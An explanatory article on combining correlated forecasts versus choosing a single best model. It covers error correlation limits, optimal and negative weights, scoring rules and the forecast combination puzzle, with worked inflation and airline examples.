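# Combining correlated forecasts and their uncertainties, compared with choosing a single best model

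## What it means to combine forecasts and what counts as the best model

Forecast combination is any rule that merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. The forecasts may come from statistical models, physical simulations or people, and the rule can be as simple as taking their mean. The alternative is to pick one source, usually the one with the best record, and ignore the rest. Economists, meteorologists and epidemiologists face this choice. They tend to have several models that disagree, each with its own stated uncertainty. The models often err in the same direction because they use much of the same data.

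Most combinations are linear, which means they multiply each forecast by a weight and add up the results. Equal weights give the simple average. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and found that combination was a topic in 13.8% of the forecasting papers that the Web of Science index listed for 2021.

### Point forecasts and their errors

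Suppose model A forecasts that next month's annual inflation rate will be 2.2%, and model B forecasts 2.9%. Each figure is a point forecast, a single number with no stated uncertainty. Inflation turns out to be 2.8%. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so A's error is +0.6 percentage points (the forecast was too low) and B's is −0.1. The simple average of the two forecasts is 2.55%, with an error of +0.25.

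One month is too little to judge a model on. Here are the errors for that month and three more, with the usual summaries:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Bias | Error variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Model B | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simple average | +0.25 | −0.55 | +0.65 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

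Bias is the mean error. B missed by 0.7 twice, but its bias is zero because the two misses had opposite signs. Error variance measures how much the errors scatter around the bias, and is the mean of the squared differences between each error and the bias. The mean squared error is the mean of the squared errors, without subtracting the bias first. It equals the squared bias plus the error variance, so for A it is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26.

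Error correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two models' errors move together. To calculate it, we subtract each model's bias from its error for each month, multiply the two results, and average the products over all months, which gives 0.15. Dividing this by the product of the errors' standard deviations, 0.5 × 0.5, gives ρ = 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that the two errors rise and fall in exact proportion, and a value of 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

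In each of the four months, either A or B was closer to the truth than their average. The average still has the lowest mean squared error of the three forecasts, because neither model was consistently the closer one and squaring gives large errors more weight. Most of the improvement came in months 1 and 4, when A and B missed in opposite directions and averaging cancelled part of their errors. In months 2 and 3 they missed in the same direction, so there was little error to cancel.

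### Forecasts that state their uncertainty

A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome. Suppose A and B each put a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around their point forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A user can then calculate the chance that inflation exceeds 3% from either distribution, which isn't possible from the point forecasts of 2.2% and 2.9% alone.

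Such a forecast should be calibrated and sharp. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, according to the *Fact sheet* on weather forecasting from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), when a reliable forecast gives a 70% chance that the temperature will pass some threshold, the temperature passes it in 70% of such cases. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is. A forecaster who issued the historical spread of inflation every month could be perfectly calibrated but of little use. The accepted aim, which *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) sets out, is therefore to make the distribution as sharp as possible while keeping it calibrated.

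Scoring rules put both qualities into one number. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe them as error measures for distributions, doing the job that squared error does for point forecasts. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The following definitions come from Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and for all of them lower is better (some authors flip the sign):

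- The log score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the density that the forecast placed on the outcome y.
- The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx. F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves.
- The Brier score is for yes-or-no events. It is (p − y)², with p the stated probability and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

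The CRPS is also the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", integrated over all x. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number.

With inflation at 2.8%, A's and B's distributions score as follows. The last two rows keep A's centre and change only its width.

| Normal distribution | Log score | CRPS |
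|---|---|---|
| B: centre 2.9, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| A: centre 2.2, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| A, overconfident: centre 2.2, standard deviation 0.2 | 3.81 | 0.49 |
| A, vague: centre 2.2, standard deviation 2.0 | 1.66 | 0.54 |

Narrowing A's distribution to 0.2 puts the outcome three standard deviations from the centre. The log score quadruples, while the CRPS rises by less than a third. The last two rows therefore rank differently under the two scores, with the vague version better on the log score and the overconfident one better on the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited observations. "The best model" therefore always means the best by a particular score.

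### Three benchmarks

Even with the score fixed, "the combination beat the individual models" can mean three quite different things.

The weakest standard for judging a combined forecast is the average member of the pool of available forecasts, calculated by averaging the models' individual scores. A harder standard is the selected model, which a forecaster would have picked using only past data. The hardest is the best model in hindsight, which is the most accurate over the test period itself.

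The errors below are invented to show how the three differ. Periods 1 to 3 are the past, and periods 4 to 6 are the test. The test results are out of sample, meaning that nobody used those outcomes to fit a model, choose one or set a weight.

| Period | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
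| **Mean squared error, 1–3** | 9.67 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | +4 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | +3 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| **Mean squared error, 4–6** | 13.67 | 8.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

In the test periods, the simple average of the forecasts has a mean squared error of 2.67, while the three models' individual errors average 7.78. A forecaster choosing a model on the first three periods would have picked Y, which has an error of 8.67 in the test periods. The combination's error is much lower than both of these figures but higher than Z's, which is 1.00.

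The simple average always does at least as well as the average member, so beating the average member is no achievement. The simple average's squared error equals the mean of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts around their own average, and a variance cannot be negative. In period 6, the members' squared errors average 8.67 and their forecasts have a variance of 8.67, so the simple average is exactly right. The median also has a guarantee. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) notes that if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every estimate below the median, which is half the crowd.

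For someone deciding whether to combine forecasts, the relevant benchmark is the model they would otherwise select. In *Forecast Combinations*, Timmermann (2006) calls this the "ex ante best" model and reports that combinations have frequently done better on average. Selection can go wrong when there is little data.

Forecasters cannot use the best model in hindsight, because they don't know which it is until the test is over. It is still a common and natural benchmark. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds*, for example, proposes the winner of a forecasting contest as the standard for judging a crowd. Combination looks much less successful against this benchmark. *To combine or not to combine* (2005) examined the 3,003 time series of the M3 forecasting competition and found that the best individual forecasts, chosen after the fact for their accuracy, did as well as the best combinations.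 The paper adds that this finding lacks practical value.

The hindsight standard also becomes harder to meet as the pool grows or the test shortens, because some model can then lead by luck. In the table, Y beats the simple average in the first half and Z beats it in the second. Neither beats it over all six periods, where the average comes to 2.33, Z to 2.50 and Y to 4.83.

### Averages and ensembles inside one model

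Two other procedures also average many numbers, and people often confuse them with forecast combination.

Forecasters can average over parameters inside a single model. A Bayesian inflation model, for instance, uses many plausible values for how strongly this month's inflation depends on last month's, produces a distribution for each value and averages those distributions. Jordan and colleagues call this a mixture of parameters. It accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but doesn't change the equation, so if the equation omits energy prices, every version omits them. Wang and colleagues distinguish forecast combination from "model averaging", a broader term for methods that allow for uncertainty about the model, particularly when estimating parameters. The output of model averaging can itself be one of the forecasts in a combination.

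The other is the single-system ensemble, which consists of many runs of one model with varied starting conditions or parameters. ECMWF's main ensemble has 51 runs. One control run uses the best available data and the unaltered model, and the other 50 start from slightly different conditions and use slightly altered versions of the model. The spread of the runs shows how fast small uncertainties grow in a chaotic atmosphere. ECMWF describes all 51 as "made by the same computer model", so a flaw in that model can bias them all in the same direction, and averaging them will not remove that bias. ECMWF now also runs an ensemble based on machine learning alongside the physics-based one. Each is a single-system ensemble, but merging the two would be a forecast combination.

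Wang and colleagues note that some fields use the term "ensemble forecast" where others use "combination forecast". Under either term, it matters whether the combined forecasts come from different models or from one model run many times. Climate scientists call a set of different models a multi-model ensemble, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change distinguishes it from ensembles that vary only the starting conditions or internal parameters of one model.

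### From Galton's ox to Bates and Granger

In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) traces the idea to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same regression coefficient. Laplace considered the formula unusable in practice because it required knowing the distribution of the errors.

The best-known early example of combining forecasts comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 entries and reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Both figures are slightly wrong, though writers still repeat them, most recently in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found a median of 1,208 lb and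 a true weight of 1,197 lb, an error of 11 lb. The mean guess, which Galton gave only later in reply to a reader's letter, equalled the true weight of 1,197 lb. By the corrected figures, the contest's single winner had also guessed 1,197 lb, so the crowd's mean was as accurate as the best individual guess, which could be identified only in hindsight.

Guesses about a single ox leave no past record to show whose guess deserves more weight, but monthly forecasts do. In 1963 the statistician George Barnard took two sets of monthly forecasts of world airline passenger miles, one from exponential smoothing (which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight) and one from a Box–Jenkins time-series model. He showed that their simple average had a smaller error variance than either set. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, describes how J. M. Bates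 and Clive Granger then let the weights differ in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) and looked for the weights that would minimise the variance of the combined error. Those weights depend on the two error variances and on ρ.

Bates and Granger argued that the common practice of keeping the better of two forecasts and discarding the other is unwise when accuracy is the goal, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use data that the other ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They warned that in the second case, combining the forecasts does not necessarily improve on the better one.

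*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the airline forecast errors for 1953. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for the simple average of the two forecasts, a fifth lower than for Box–Jenkins alone. In July one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so the average was 21 too low. Over the twelve months, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors works out at about 0.55.

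## How correlation between errors limits the gain from combining

In the airline forecasts of 1953, averaging cut the mean squared error from 188 to 150. With uncorrelated errors it would have fallen to roughly 100, so correlation removed more than half of the possible gain. With perfectly correlated errors it would have been roughly 190, which is no improvement.

We assume at first that no model is biased, so mean squared error equals error variance. The general relation then follows from a few lines of algebra.

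### Averaging equally good models

Suppose that N models all have error variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ. The error of the simple average is the sum of the N errors divided by N. The variance of that sum contains N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the simple average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

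Only the second term shrinks as N grows. The first leaves a floor of ρσ², which no number of extra models can lower.

The same result can be put as a head count. The average of n models with independent errors has variance σ²/n, so we can ask which n would match N correlated models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds on their precision as "remarkably low". For equal variances and correlations, the equivalent number is

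n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The table sets σ² = 1 and gives the equivalent number in brackets.

| Models averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| 2 | 0.50 (2) | 0.75 (1.33) | 0.95 (1.05) |
| 5 | 0.20 (5) | 0.60 (1.67) | 0.92 (1.09) |
| 10 | 0.10 (10) | 0.55 (1.82) | 0.91 (1.10) |
| 100 | 0.01 (100) | 0.505 (1.98) | 0.901 (1.11) |
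| Limit | 0 (no limit) | 0.50 (2) | 0.90 (1.11) |

In every column, combining two models gives half of the attainable reduction in error variance, and combining ten gives nine tenths. The size of the attainable reduction depends on the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, combining even infinitely many models cuts the standard deviation of the error by only 5%.

Negative correlation would help a great deal, but it is hard to achieve in a large group. If two models had ρ = −1 and equal variances, their errors would cancel completely in the average. With N models, the correlation shared by every pair can't fall below −1/(N − 1), because below that the variance of the average would be negative. For eleven models, the limit is −0.1.

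If each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share and a part specific to that model, averaging shrinks the specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. The floor ρσ² is therefore the variance of the shared part. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) proves that the error variance approaches this same floor as the number of models grows, whether the forecasts are combined with equal weights or the best possible weights, provided that all the models carry the shared error in full and no other common factor links the specific parts.

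Correlation can rise because the models improve, so a high ρ is not in itself a defect. If the models' shared error and their separate errors each have variance 0.5, then ρ = 0.5. If better engineering cuts the variance of the separate errors to 0.05, ρ rises to 0.91. The floor is still 0.5, but each model alone now has an error variance of only 0.55, so there is less to gain from combining them.

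### How correlated forecast errors are in practice

Some of the shared error is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable shock to the economy adds the same amount to the error of every forecast made before it. Elliott looked at forecasts of real US output since 1980 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey with a changing panel. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors. Few pairs had correlations below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1.

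Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected correlations between experts from earlier studies: 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. However, their paper mainly concerns correlation between the experts' estimates, which is not the same as ρ. Two good forecasters will produce similar estimates because both follow the truth, even if their errors are unrelated. Elliott's figures are more direct evidence of how much averaging can help.

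### Optimal weights

Models are rarely equally good, and a weighted average can favour the better ones. Let model 1 be the more accurate of two, with standard deviation σ₁, and let model 2 have the larger standard deviation σ₂. Give model 1 the weight w and model 2 the weight 1 − w. The variance of the combined error is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

As a function of w this is a parabola that opens upwards, so its minimum lies where the slope is zero:

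2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0

Solving for w gives the Bates–Granger weight on model 1:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Putting it back into V gives the smallest variance that any weights can reach:

V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator in both formulas is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If the models are equally accurate, w* is one half regardless of the correlation. If their errors are uncorrelated, each model's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance.

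For N models, Wang and colleagues credit Newbold and Granger (1974) with the extension. Collect the error variances and covariances in a matrix Σ, and write **1** for a column of N ones. Then

w* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**), with error variance 1 / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

Suppose three models each have an error variance of 1. A and B are near-duplicates with an error correlation of 0.9, and C has an error correlation of 0.5 with each of them. The formula gives A and B weights of 0.26 each and C a weight of 0.47. C is no more accurate than the others, but it gets nearly half the weight because the errors of A and B largely overlap. The optimal combination has an error variance of 0.737, against 0.756 for the simple average of all three. The simple average of A and C alone has an error variance of 0.750, so adding B makes the simple average slightly worse even though B is as accurate as the other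 two.

Hogarth concluded in 1978 that adding an expert who lowers a panel's average correlation can help more than adding one with a better individual record, according to Broomell and Budescu's summary of his analysis.

Elliott shows that equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of Σ has the same sum, meaning that each model's variance plus its covariances with the others comes to the same total. This holds when all variances are equal and all correlations are equal, but also in many other cases.

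With known covariances, the optimal combination is never worse than the best individual model. Using that model alone is itself a combination, with a weight of one on it and zero on the rest. The optimal weights minimise the variance over all weights that sum to one, and this set includes that choice, so the minimum can't be higher than the best model's own variance. For two models the gain has an explicit form:

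σ₁² − V* = σ₁²(σ₁ − ρσ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The numerator is a square and the denominator is a variance, so the gain can't be negative. This guarantee doesn't hold when the weights are estimated from past errors.

### Zero and negative weights

The gain disappears when σ₁ = ρσ₂, that is, when ρ equals σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. The weight on the weaker model is

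1 − w* = σ₁(σ₁ − ρσ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The variance-minimizing weight on the less accurate forecast is positive when the error correlation ρ is below the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger, zero when ρ equals that ratio, and negative when ρ is above it. The weights and error variances below are for standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, which give a ratio of 0.83.

| ρ | Weight on better model | Weight on weaker model | Variance: better model | Variance: simple average | Variance: optimal weights |
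|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.29 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | −2.94 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.45 |

When the better model misses by one unit, the weaker one misses in the same direction by ρσ₂/σ₁ units on average. At ρ = 0.83 this is exactly one unit. The weaker model's error is then the better model's error plus unrelated noise, so adding the weaker forecast can only add that noise. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, assume that every other model's error is the best model's error plus an independent deviation, and find that no linear combination can beat the best model. The result is correct, but it depends on that assumption, which fixes every correlation with the best model at the value where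 the gain is zero. The assumption fits a case in which the best model already uses all the information in the others.

Above that value, the weaker model becomes useful again, but with a negative weight. At ρ = 0.9, it misses by 1.08 units on average when the better model misses by one. Suppose the better model forecasts inflation of 2.2% and the weaker one 2.9%. Since the weaker model tends to err in the same direction but further, its higher forecast suggests that both are too high. The optimal combination is therefore 2.2 − 0.29 × 0.7, or about 2.0%, which is below both forecasts.

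The gain from this is small unless the correlation is extreme, and then it depends on knowing the correlation very precisely. A forecaster who used the weights for ρ = 0.99 when the true value was 0.9 would get an error variance of 2.9, almost three times that of the better model alone. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances. The two forecasts then hardly differ, so the denominator of the weight formula is close to zero and small changes in the inputs change the weights a lot.

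Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero or forbid them in advance. Radchenko and colleagues accept that this has merits but point out that it isn't optimal. Forbidding negative weights has the same effect as assuming less correlation than estimated. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) bases this on Jagannathan and Ma's result that the best non-negative weights are also the best unrestricted weights for an altered covariance matrix, in which some variances and covariances are smaller. At ρ = 0.9 in the table, the covariance is 1.08 and the weaker model's variance is 1.44. Forbidding negative weights is equivalent to replacing these with 1.00 and 1.28, which makes the unrestricted weight on the weaker model exactly zero. The combined forecast then has a variance of 1.00, when 0.98 was possible.

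### When a simple average beats the better model

A simple average ignores all this and gives each of the two models a weight of one half. Its error variance is (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4. It beats the better model if this is less than σ₁². Writing r for the ratio σ₂/σ₁, which is at least 1, and multiplying out, the condition becomes

r² + 2ρr − 3 < 0

so r must lie below −ρ + √(ρ² + 3).

An equal-weight average of two forecasts has a lower error variance than the better forecast alone only if the ratio of the weaker model's error standard deviation to the better model's is below a limit. This limit falls as the correlation ρ between their errors rises. With uncorrelated errors it is 1.73, so the weaker model can have up to three times the error variance of the better one. The limit is 1.30 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.05 at ρ = 0.9, which allows the weaker model only about 11% more error variance. The 1953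 airline forecasts had a ratio of about 1.02, well below the limit of 1.27 for their correlation of 0.55.

If the two models' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the simple average stops beating the better model when the error correlation ρ reaches 0.65, but the optimal weight on the weaker model stays positive up to 0.83. Between those two values, including the weaker model can still reduce the error, but only if its weight is less than one half.

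A model is "encompassed" by others if its forecasts add nothing once theirs are known, so its optimal weight is zero. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) warns that including such a model with fixed weights, such as those of the simple average, may make the combination less efficient. But the paper doesn't recommend always dropping encompassed models, because one of them may become the most accurate after an abrupt change in the economy.

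In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Elliott found that most pairs of forecasters had similar error variances. He suggests this is because very poor forecasters tend to stop submitting forecasts. Similar accuracy makes the condition easier to meet, but the high correlations between errors move the limit closer to 1. They also reduce the gain from combining. At ρ = 0.9, averaging two equally accurate forecasters lowers the error variance by 5%.

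### The spread between forecasts

Everything so far concerns variances over many periods. The rule that the simple average's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread holds for every single outcome, and it needs no assumptions about correlation or bias. To derive it, let fᵢ be the forecasts, f̄ their simple average and y the outcome. For each forecast,

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

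Square both sides and average over the models. The cross term drops out, because the deviations fᵢ − f̄ sum to zero. What remains is

mean of (fᵢ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

The first term on the right is the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) derived the equation in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* for weighted averages of neural networks, with positive weights that sum to one. They called the spread the "ambiguity", and the equation is now known as the ambiguity decomposition.

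In month 1 of the inflation example, models A and B had errors of +0.6 and −0.1, so the average of their forecasts had an error of +0.25. Its squared error, 0.0625, equals the mean of the two models' squared errors, 0.185, minus the spread of their errors, 0.1225. In month 3 the errors were +0.6 and +0.7. The mean squared error was 0.425 but the spread was only 0.0025, so averaging the forecasts removed almost none of the squared error.

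Whenever the forecasts differ, the spread is positive, so the simple average's squared error is below the members' mean squared error. It can still be higher than that of the best member, which may be far below the mean. Over a run of periods, the simple average beats the best model only if the average spread is larger than the gap between the members' mean squared error and the best model's. With error standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the mean error variance is 1.22, so the gap is 0.22. The expected spread is 0.31 at ρ = 0.5, so the average beats the better model, but it is only 0.07 at ρ = 0.9, so the better model is more accurate on its own.

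Making the models disagree more improves their average only if the spread among the forecasts grows by more than the members' mean squared error. Greater disagreement usually comes with larger member errors. For example, adding independent random noise with variance τ² to each of N forecasts raises the expected spread by τ²(1 − 1/N) but raises the members' mean squared error by τ², so the average's expected squared error rises by τ²/N.

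Krogh and Vedelsby's experiment shows the same trade-off. They trained five small neural networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples. They withheld a different set of examples from each network to make the networks disagree more, though this left each with less to learn from. Over twelve runs, the networks' averaged output had about the same error with 40 examples withheld from each network as with none withheld. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it.

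The spread is useful in practice because it can be calculated before the outcome is known. By the decomposition, the members' mean squared error is at least as large as the spread. The error can still be large when the spread is small, since models that agree closely may all be wrong.

### Shared bias and shared information

Suppose that every model has the same bias b. Averaging leaves it in full, and the mean squared error of the simple average becomes

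b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With b = 0.5, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a single model has a mean squared error of 1.25. Combining ten models reduces it to 0.80, and combining an unlimited number would reduce it to 0.75. The correlation ρ does not account for bias, so a forecaster who relied on ρ alone would overrate the combination. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) avoids this by using a matrix of mean squared errors and mean products of errors, without subtracting the biases first.

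If the bias is stable, the forecaster can estimate it from past errors and add a constant to the combined forecast to correct it. Elliott's formula for the optimal combination includes such a constant. Negative weights can also remove bias when the models share it to different degrees. If two models have biases of 1 and 2, averaging them gives a bias of 1.5, while weights of 2 and −1 give zero. But if their errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, those weights make the error variance five times that of either model alone. Adding a constant removes the same bias without raising the variance, at least when the size of the bias is known.

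Shared information is harder to correct for. Broomell and Budescu describe an experiment in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their estimates had a mean correlation of 0.60. In the paper's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the indicators and adds some random error. The estimates of two experts who weight all the indicators equally differ only by that error, while those of two experts who each rely on a single, different indicator are still as correlated as the two indicators, apart from the random error. Choosing models with different inputs therefore helps less than it seems to when the inputs are correlated.

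Averaging forecasts also gives too much weight to information the forecasters share. Suppose a published survey estimates next quarter's growth with an error variance of 1, and each of ten analysts has an equally accurate private estimate. All eleven errors are independent. Each analyst averages the survey with the private estimate, which is the best way to combine the two. Each forecast then has an error variance of 0.5, and any two forecasts have an error correlation of 0.5 because both include the survey's error.

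The simple average of the ten forecasts still gives the survey a weight of one half, and its error variance is 0.275. With more analysts, this would fall towards 0.25 but never below it. Someone who had all eleven original estimates would weight them equally and get an error variance of 0.09. A forecaster who has only the ten forecasts and the published survey can get the same result by giving the analysts' average a weight of 1.82 and the survey a weight of −0.82. The negative weight offsets the excess weight the survey gets from being included in all ten forecasts.

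## Why equal weights often beat estimated weights

If the error variances and covariances are known, the optimal weights can't do worse than equal weights. In practice, forecasters have to estimate them from past errors, and the simple average often has a lower error out of sample. Clemen raised this in 1989, and Stock and Watson named it the "forecast combination puzzle" in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004).

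Stock and Watson forecast output growth from quarterly data for 1959–1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values. Combinations of these forecasts often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, used weights that depended least on each forecast's recent performance.

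### Weights as regression coefficients

Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that estimating the optimal weights is a regression problem. The forecaster regresses past outcomes on the past forecasts, with no constant and with coefficients that must sum to one. The coefficients are the estimated weights. For two forecasts f₁ and f₂ of the outcome y, the regression becomes

y − f₂ = w(f₁ − f₂) + e

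The left side is the error of forecast 2, and w is the share of the gap between the forecasts that best predicts it. Least squares gives

ŵ = Σ(y − f₂)(f₁ − f₂) / Σ(f₁ − f₂)²

If the two forecasts are always close together, the gaps are small and contain little information about w.

The 1953 airline forecasts show how estimated weights can go wrong. Liu and Vasnev reprint the monthly errors, so we can estimate the weights on the first half of the year and apply them to the second half.

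| | Weight on exponential smoothing | Mean squared error, January–June | Mean squared error, July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1 | 164 | 228 |
| Box–Jenkins | 0 | 289 | 86 |
| Simple average | 0.5 | 206 | 94 |
| Regression weights | 1.26 | 158 | 349 |

In the three months of the first half with the largest errors, both forecasts missed in the same direction and Box–Jenkins missed by more. The regression therefore gave Box–Jenkins a weight of −0.26. In July the forecasts missed in opposite directions, and the combination with these weights was 33 too high.

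There was also very little to gain from estimating the weights. Weights fitted to the whole year in hindsight would have been 0.47 and 0.53, with a mean squared error of 149.9, compared with 150.0 for the simple average.

### What estimation error costs

For two unbiased forecasts, using a fixed weight w instead of the optimal weight w* adds (w − w*)² var(f₁ − f₂) to the error variance. An estimated weight varies from sample to sample, so it adds a cost of this kind even if it is right on average. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive the cost by treating the weight as a random quantity from the start. If the estimate ŵ is independent of the current forecasts, the combined forecast is still unbiased, but its variance rises by

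var(ŵ) × var(f₁ − f₂)

In the earlier example, the two models' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. The optimal weights give an error variance of 0.87, against 0.91 for the simple average. The difference between the forecasts has a variance of 1.24. If the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.2, it adds 0.04 × 1.24 = 0.05 to the error variance, for a total of 0.92. The simple average is then slightly better.

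The estimated weight ŵ on forecast f₁ usually isn't independent of the forecasts, because forecasters fit the models and the weights to the same data. The combination then has a bias of cov(ŵ, f₁ − f₂), even if both forecasts are unbiased. When this covariance is positive, the higher forecast tends to get more weight, so the combination is too high on average. Claeskens and colleagues also show that a combination with random weights may have a larger variance than one of the individual forecasts.

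Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, had already used simulations to attribute the puzzle to estimation error. In their simulations, a series depends on its last two values plus random noise. One forecast uses only the latest value, and the other only the value before it. Claeskens and colleagues reran a version of this a million times, using 30 observations to estimate the weight each time. They gave both forecasting models their true parameters, so all the estimation error came from the weight. The table shows the variance of the combined forecast's error in four of their cases, where the noise has a variance of 1.

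| Effect of the last value, and of the one before | Mean estimated weight on first forecast | Equal weights | Estimated optimal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| 0.5, −0.8 | 0.23 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 2.32 |

Estimating the optimal weight raised the error variance by 3–4% when the two forecasts were equally good and lowered it by up to about 15% when one was much better. The squared bias was negligible throughout, so nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the extra variance.

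### How large the gain has to be

A loss of 3–4% is small, so it can explain the puzzle only if the gain from optimal weights is usually even smaller. Elliott and Liao (2025) examine that gain in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*.

In a regression on T past outcomes, the variance of ŵ is roughly V*/(T var(f₁ − f₂)), where V* is the error variance with the true optimal weights. Multiplying by var(f₁ − f₂) gives an estimation cost of V*/T. With m forecasts there are m − 1 free weights, because the last one follows from the others, and the cost becomes (m − 1)V*/T. Estimated weights therefore have a lower expected error than the simple average only if

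(V_average − V*) / V* > (m − 1)/T

For ten forecasts and 40 quarters of past data, the right side is 9/40, so estimated weights would beat the simple average only if the simple average's error variance were more than 22.5% above the optimum. If it were only 5% above, estimating weights that beat the simple average would take more than 180 quarters, or 45 years, of forecasts from the same ten sources.

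Two forecasts require fewer observations. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the gain is 4.5%, so 23 observations are enough. If an unforeseeable shock with a variance of 1 also adds to both forecasts' errors, the optimal weights stay the same, but the error variances of the optimal and equal-weight combinations rise to 1.87 and 1.91. The relative gain falls to 2.1%, and the forecaster needs 48 observations. Elliott and Liao find that the choice of weights matters less when the outcome is harder to forecast, for the same reason.

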